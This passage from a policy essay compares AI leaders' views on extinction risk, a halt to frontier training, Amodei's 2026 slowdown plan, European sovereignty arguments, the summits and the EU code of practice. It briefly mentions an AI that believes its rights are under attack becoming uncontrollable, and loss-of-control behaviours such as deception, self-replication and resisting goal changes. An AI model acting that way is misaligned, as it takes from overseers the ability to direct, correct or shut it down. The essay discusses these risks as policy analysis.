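The next premise is that competition makes labs less cautious. A lab that spends an extra six months testing may lose customers, staff and investors to one that doesn't. The best evidence for this came from Hassabis and Amodei at Davos, where both said they would prefer a slower pace but neither offered to slow down alone. Transformer called their situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab would be better off if all slowed down but none will go first.

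Leahy concludes that states have to stop frontier training because companies can't. He has compared AI developers to oil companies, which nobody expects to solve climate change by themselves. He also rejects the idea that it would help if a careful developer or a friendly country built superintelligence first. In an August 2026 interview summarised in *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming* (Ashby, 2026), he called superintelligence "an adversary", not a weapon or a tool, and said that any nation that built it would be destroyed. He differs most from Hassabis on this point, since Hassabis thinks it matters a great deal who builds the first such system and how.

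In 2023 Leahy's main proposal was a legal cap on the computing power used to train any model. Inspectors could enforce a cap by counting chips and hours, without having to understand the model. That October, his colleagues at Conjecture helped draft a treaty proposal under which a single international organisation would do all advanced AI research and member states would ban it everywhere else. The organisation resembles Hassabis's CERN for AI safety, but it would replace Google DeepMind's frontier work, whereas his laboratory would operate alongside the company.

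Since then, Leahy has spent at least as much effort on campaigning as on proposals. In late 2024 he and four co-authors published *The Compendium*, which argues at length that AI companies are racing towards extinction. One of them, Andrea Miotti, had worked on policy at Conjecture and now runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns to "prohibit the development of superintelligent AI". Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that by September 2026 legislators in both the United States and Britain had bills to ban it.

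The demand has narrowed, at least on paper, but the practical difference may be small. Nobody knows in advance which training run will cross the threshold, so a cautious regulator would have to stop developers well before they reach it.

### Whether careful building feeds the race

Leahy's side can point to the history of the leading labs. Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they didn't want Google, which already owned DeepMind, to reach AGI first. In 2021, a group of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic, which has since presented itself as the more safety-minded company (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). Both companies were meant to be more careful than the labs before them, but they also became competitors that other labs had to keep up with.

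Hassabis can reply that if Google DeepMind stopped, the race would continue with one fewer careful developer. That is probably true of any single lab, but if every lab acts on this argument, none will stop. The argument justifies staying in the race only while a developer is also working hard for rules that would bind everyone, so Hassabis's defence depends on his proposals of 2023 and 2026. In August 2025, governments took the first step he asked for when the UN General Assembly set up an international scientific panel on AI, often compared to the IPCC. But the panel only assesses evidence and has no power to audit a developer or slow one down.

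One point in his side's favor is that if someone is going to build superintelligence regardless, frontier labs' safety research on their own models may be the only preparation anyone makes. A failed halt would have prevented some of that research.

### Whether anyone could enforce a halt

The main objection to Leahy is that a halt might stop only the developers willing to obey it, while dishonest ones build the same systems in secret. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, accepted that a halt would have to be enforced. He refused to sign the pause letter because it asked for too little, and wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Few governments would agree to that, but a treaty without a credible penalty would be easy to break.

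Training in secret would be hard, though, because frontier models require huge numbers of specialised chips from very few manufacturers, and data centres that draw as much electricity as a town. Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding these data centres. The harder problem is that researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so regulators would have to keep lowering the cap until it eventually covered machines that thousands of organisations own. Hassabis's example of the programmer in the garage illustrates the same point about hardware. Limiting chip production as well would slow this down, but it would harm people who use chips for other purposes much more.

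Leahy's claim that superintelligence would destroy whoever built it partly answers the concern that states would cheat on a halt. A state that believed him would expect cheating to lead to its own destruction, whereas a state that breaks a nuclear treaty gains a weapon. But governments would have to really believe the claim, and even then they would be tempted to build systems just short of superintelligence, which would bring them money and military power.

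Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 staff at the labs, including Amodei and a senior Google DeepMind safety researcher, had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, should that become necessary. The signatories evidently think these tools are still missing, which supports the claim that nobody can enforce a halt today, but they also think the tools are worth building.

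### Responses to Amodei's call to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei published the most detailed plan for slowing AI development that any head of a frontier lab had offered. Outside evaluators would get permanent, employee-like access to the labs, with offices, badges and company laptops. Governments would regulate frontier companies and help them coordinate, first among democracies and then, if possible, with authoritarian states such as China. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to admitting the evaluators, according to ABC News, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown.

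Hassabis supported Amodei within days, writing on X that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). This was consistent with his answer at Davos and did not commit Google DeepMind to anything specific.

Microsoft's leadership also called for a slowdown, according to The Information's *Is Anthropic Making Claude Too Human to Control?*, but Suleyman used the occasion to criticise Anthropic. In an essay of 16 September, he argued that Anthropic was training Claude to expect that it might be conscious, and that an AI which believed its rights were under attack could become impossible to control (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*). Microsoft invests in Anthropic and pays for its models, and Suleyman had said in June that he wanted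 to eliminate that cost, so he was criticising a supplier he hoped to replace. His worry is still a genuine argument about loss of control, consistent with what he had written about autonomy the year before. No public reply to the slowdown plan itself has been found from Suleyman, Legg, Mostaque or Leahy.

Leahy's allies wanted much more than Amodei was offering. On 23 September, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act immediately "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Altman, who supported a slower pace, had already said that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would still be rapid.

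## Open weights, sovereignty and the change from Bletchley to Paris

What each company sells may not fully explain these positions. A developer that has published a model's weights can't take them back, so its chief executive has a reason to dislike talk of extinction. A developer that keeps its weights private can cite the risk of extinction as a reason for others to keep theirs private too. If business strategy alone determined these positions, the leaders of open-weight companies would dismiss the risk and the leaders of closed ones would warn about it.

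### Release policy and belief

Mistral fits this expectation best. Its first models were free for anyone to use and alter, and Mensch regards extinction as science fiction. He was frank about the commercial purpose of open release when he testified to a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026, calling it a technique for decentralising the market and displacing established companies (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026).

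Mensch's scepticism evidently didn't depend on Mistral releasing all its weights, though. In February 2024 the company launched Mistral Large, then its best model, without releasing the weights, and he made his remark about AGI and God two months later. In the year after the launch, Mistral published some models freely, limited others to research use and sold the rest as a service.

Stability AI is an exception to this pattern. Four weeks after Mostaque signed the pause letter, his company published the weights of its first StableLM language models. His reasons for signing were consistent with the release, but no one could have predicted from his release policy that he would sign.

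Google DeepMind kept the weights of its Gemini models private but, from February 2024, released the weights of smaller models called Gemma. Hassabis acknowledged existential risk both before and after Gemma's release. Releasing only the smaller models' weights is consistent with his view that present models are safe enough and later ones may not be. It also serves a company that wants to sell its best product and attract developers with a free one, so the releases alone don't show which motive mattered more.

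Aleph Alpha was much less open than Mistral. It sold its Luminous models under proprietary terms, although customers could run them on their own machines. In August 2024 it published the weights of a small model, Pharia-1, under a licence that allowed only non-commercial research and teaching. It pitched customer control, which doesn't require publishing anything. Sovereignty and open weights are therefore separate explanations, though Mistral combines them.

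Peter Sarlin and Torsten Reil, who are outside the group of seven, don't fit easily with either explanation, because both signed the extinction statement. Sarlin's company, Silo AI, published open-weight models for European languages and presented them as a contribution to Europe's digital independence. Reil's company, Helsing, sells European armies AI that doesn't come from America.

### The sovereignty argument

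The sovereignty argument is that strict regulation leaves Europe buying from abroad the technology its economy and armies depend on. Complying with a complicated law costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, and American companies can absorb that cost while their European challengers can't. On this view, anyone who persuades legislators to fear AI helps the American incumbents, intentionally or not.

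Andrulis made this case to the Bundestag's digital committee in May 2023, two months after the pause letter. In his written statement, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme von Jonas Andrulis*, he put Aleph Alpha's funding so far at €28 million, roughly a thousandth of OpenAI's. He wrote that customers were already raising the draft AI Act in contract negotiations, although none of it applied yet. He was not surprised that well-funded companies from outside Europe were calling for strong regulation, since they had armies of lawyers to deal with it. He also asked how a small firm was supposed to show that it had reduced every foreseeable risk to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law.

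The question was fair, because the draft he was criticising imposed those duties on every foundation model (the usual term then for a large general-purpose model), including ones far too weak to threaten anyone's survival.

Andrulis did not mention extinction in the submission. He came close to giving a view on a halt when he wrote that "we" could not stop or slow the development of AI, only shape it to some degree. By "we" he seems to have meant Germany or Europe. The remark shows what he thought was feasible, but we can't infer from it how dangerous he thought AI was.

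Mensch appeared before the French Sénat on 22 May 2024. In the excerpts published as French Tech Journal's *Spotlight Interview*, he described Mistral as an alternative to leaving control of AI to the four companies that had captured most of the value in technology over the previous 20 years. He called the American cloud providers "both competitors and partners". The subject was delicate because Microsoft had bought a small stake in Mistral three months earlier and begun selling its models. The deal annoyed some European legislators who had heard the case for an independent champion.

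In his 2026 testimony, Mensch said that Mistral, which then had about 1,000 employees, had five people working on compliance. He considered this bearable for Mistral but frightening for somebody starting out. He has a point, since five people would have been more than a quarter of the company when it was founded. His argument is strong against duties that fall on every developer but weak against duties that fall only on frontier models, because a company that can afford a frontier training run can also afford compliance staff.

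The fear of dependence is well founded. In May 2026 European institutions still largely lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026). But this fear is not limited to people who dismiss extinction risk. A European who feared losing control of AI might also want a European frontier lab, since a continent without one has little influence over how labs elsewhere behave.

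### France, Germany and the AI Act

Cédric O, Mistral's co-founder and its public-affairs adviser until February 2024, blames alarm over AI for the Act's rules on large models. He told the same inquiry that the European Commission decided after "Elon Musk's letter" on systemic risks that it urgently had to regulate these models (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026)). He presumably meant the pause letter, which Musk signed. O found it strange that the EU was regulating a technology and not its uses. The law doesn't regulate hammers, he said, but it does forbid hitting people with them. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, replied that a hammer doesn't decide where it strikes.

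O said the provisions he objected to dated from September 2023. Duties for foundation models were older, since Andrulis had attacked them in May. The plan to put stricter duties on the most powerful models was new that autumn.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models. They proposed that developers follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties, and argued that the danger lay in applications rather than the underlying technology. Mensch made the same argument publicly that month.

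French governments had wanted national technology champions long before Mistral existed, so O's previous job as a minister doesn't establish that the company had captured the French position. Barrot, the digital minister, and Bouverot, the future summit envoy, had also just signed the same openness statement as Mensch, but that doesn't show who persuaded whom. Germany had its own champion to protect, Aleph Alpha, which announced its half-billion-dollar funding round that same month.

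The resistance narrowed the law but did not stop it. The compromise of December 2023 places fairly light duties on providers of most general-purpose models and stricter ones on providers of models with "systemic risk". The EU presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

O still thinks this makes no sense. He told the inquiry that a developer above the threshold has to request authorisation, but the Act requires it only to notify the Commission. He also said that the rule hurts small companies, which is hard to believe while a training run of that size costs tens of millions of dollars. His better point was that powerful models will become easier to train. The independent experts who drafted the EU's safety rules for such models shared this concern. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security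 Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold to cover only the most advanced models.

### Promises at Bletchley and Seoul

While governments argued over the Act, many of the same companies were making voluntary promises about extreme risk. The table follows the official lists.

| Company | Confirmed for Bletchley (November 2023) | Bletchley statement on model testing | Original Seoul commitments (May 2024) | EU code of practice (2025) |
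| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aleph Alpha | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as Google |
| Inflection | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stability AI | Yes | – | – | – |
| Conjecture | Yes | – | – | – |

A dash means the company is not on the list. By the time of the Seoul summit, Suleyman had moved from Inflection to Microsoft and Mostaque had left Stability AI.

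The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists all seven companies among the organisations confirmed for Bletchley. According to the government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants considered misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing. They also debated open-source models, which some thought especially risky and others useful for safety research. Google DeepMind, Inflection and Microsoft had published safety policies a few days before the summit. Mistral had released its first model only five weeks before the summit and had not published a safety policy.

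On the second day, ten companies agreed with governments to collaborate on testing the next generation of models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) gives developers the responsibility to "devise and conduct safety testing", while accepting that deployers and users also have duties. Mistral thus endorsed a larger role for model developers than Mensch had described a month earlier, when he placed responsibility on application makers. The text refers only to national security, safety and societal risks, so Mistral did not have to endorse any claim about extinction.

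The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 were far more demanding. The UK government named 16 companies that had agreed to them, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Inflection and Mistral. Each company promised to define the level at which a risk became intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. The companies were to publish details before the next summit, in France, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. On paper this was a conditional halt, but each company would decide for itself when the condition applied. Mistral agreed to the commitments the day before Mensch warned the senators about the four American giants.

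Mistral did not keep the promise on time. A week after the Paris summit, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most signatories, including Mistral, had not fully kept it. In late 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a tracker run by the American evaluation group METR, still listed Mistral and Inflection among the companies with no published safety framework. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI had published theirs.

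Mistral's failure to publish a framework is only modest evidence of what its chief executive believed. Writing one takes staff, and Inflection, whose founder had taken the danger seriously, didn't publish one either after he left. But Mistral grew quickly in those 18 months, and a company whose chief executive expected catastrophe would probably have written one.

### What changed in Paris

The French hosts called their meeting of 10 and 11 February 2025 a summit for "action" on AI, replacing the word "safety" in the British title. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025) records that Bouverot discussed the plans with French legislators, alongside a Google France executive, five days before the summit opened. The programme put safety under the heading of trust, next to work, culture, public-interest AI and global governance. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of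 private investment in France, and the European Commission launched a plan to mobilise €200 billion across the EU. About 60 countries endorsed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. US Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety.

This suited Mensch, who had already wanted attention on competition and adoption. Around the summit he announced that Mistral would invest several billion euros in a data centre south of Paris, and Mistral and Helsing agreed to develop defence systems together. France also promoted a giant data-centre project, Campus IA, as its flagship. In 2026 a deputy asked Mensch how the project could serve French sovereignty when it was funded by Abu Dhabi and partnered with the American chipmaker Nvidia. Mensch replied that Mistral's stake was tiny and that Europe lacked investors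 on the necessary scale. He thought foreign money was acceptable as long as Europeans kept control.

No leader in the group is known to have changed his mind about the danger of extinction between the Bletchley and Paris summits. Hassabis, Mostaque and Leahy all renewed their warnings between late 2024 and the eve of the Paris summit. Mensch had not been persuaded at Bletchley, so he had nothing to retract.

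The hosts and the politics had changed. Britain had built its summit around frontier risk, in which its prime minister, Rishi Sunak, took a personal interest. Macron wanted France to attract data centres, and Donald Trump had returned to the White House three weeks before the Paris summit. Some of the work begun at Bletchley continued, but without the attention of heads of government. In January 2025 Bengio's team published the first full edition of the scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley, and on 7 February the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gained additional signatories.

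### The EU code of practice

Loss of control came up again in the code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies signed at the start, including Mistral and Aleph Alpha, while Meta refused, claiming that the code restricted innovation. The official list in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) also includes Google and Microsoft. Meta and Mistral had both built their reputations on open weights, so openness didn't determine a company's attitude to the code either.

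The chapter on safety and security requires developers to always assess four risks, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This falls short of existential risk, since people could lose control of one model and recover, but it includes deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed, the behaviour that Leahy and Hassabis worry about.

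Under the code, a developer must analyse each risk before releasing a covered model and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must add safeguards and reassess the model. The developer must also consider how easily others could remove those safeguards, a particular problem for open-weight models. Harmful manipulation, one of the risks the code covers, is close to Mensch's own fear about AI and voters, so he can work on that concern under the code while also addressing the risk he dismisses.

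These duties apply only to models with systemic risk, and the drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would have any. Aleph Alpha was almost certainly not one of them. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. A model with seven billion parameters, like Pharia-1, would need to train on roughly 240 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold, far more than any developer was using. Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024 with 123 billion parameters, would have reached it at about 14 trillion. That amount was realistic, since Meta used about 15 trillion for a model it released the same week, but Mistral did not publish its own figure.

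Signing committed Aleph Alpha to little more than promises about transparency and copyright, but it may have obliged Mistral to examine loss of control. Neither signature shows that a chief executive had come to fear loss of control. Even a sceptic had enough reason to sign, because the Commission offered signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that proved their compliance in other ways.

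Mistral had tried to postpone the obligations. On 3 July 2025 the EU AI Champions Initiative, a business alliance launched at the Paris summit, sent the Commission a letter asking it to suspend the main duties for two years, for general-purpose models and for high-risk uses such as recruitment. Press reports, which are weaker evidence than an official list, named Mistral among the companies behind the letter. The other six leaders are not known to have asked for a delay.

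The Commission let the rules for general-purpose models take effect that August as planned, but by May 2026 the EU was preparing to postpone the rules for high-risk uses. O told the inquiry that he regretted the planned delay. His new company makes educational AI for children, one of the uses those rules cover. He admitted the rules were bad for his business but thought they should apply to anyone who gives AI to children.
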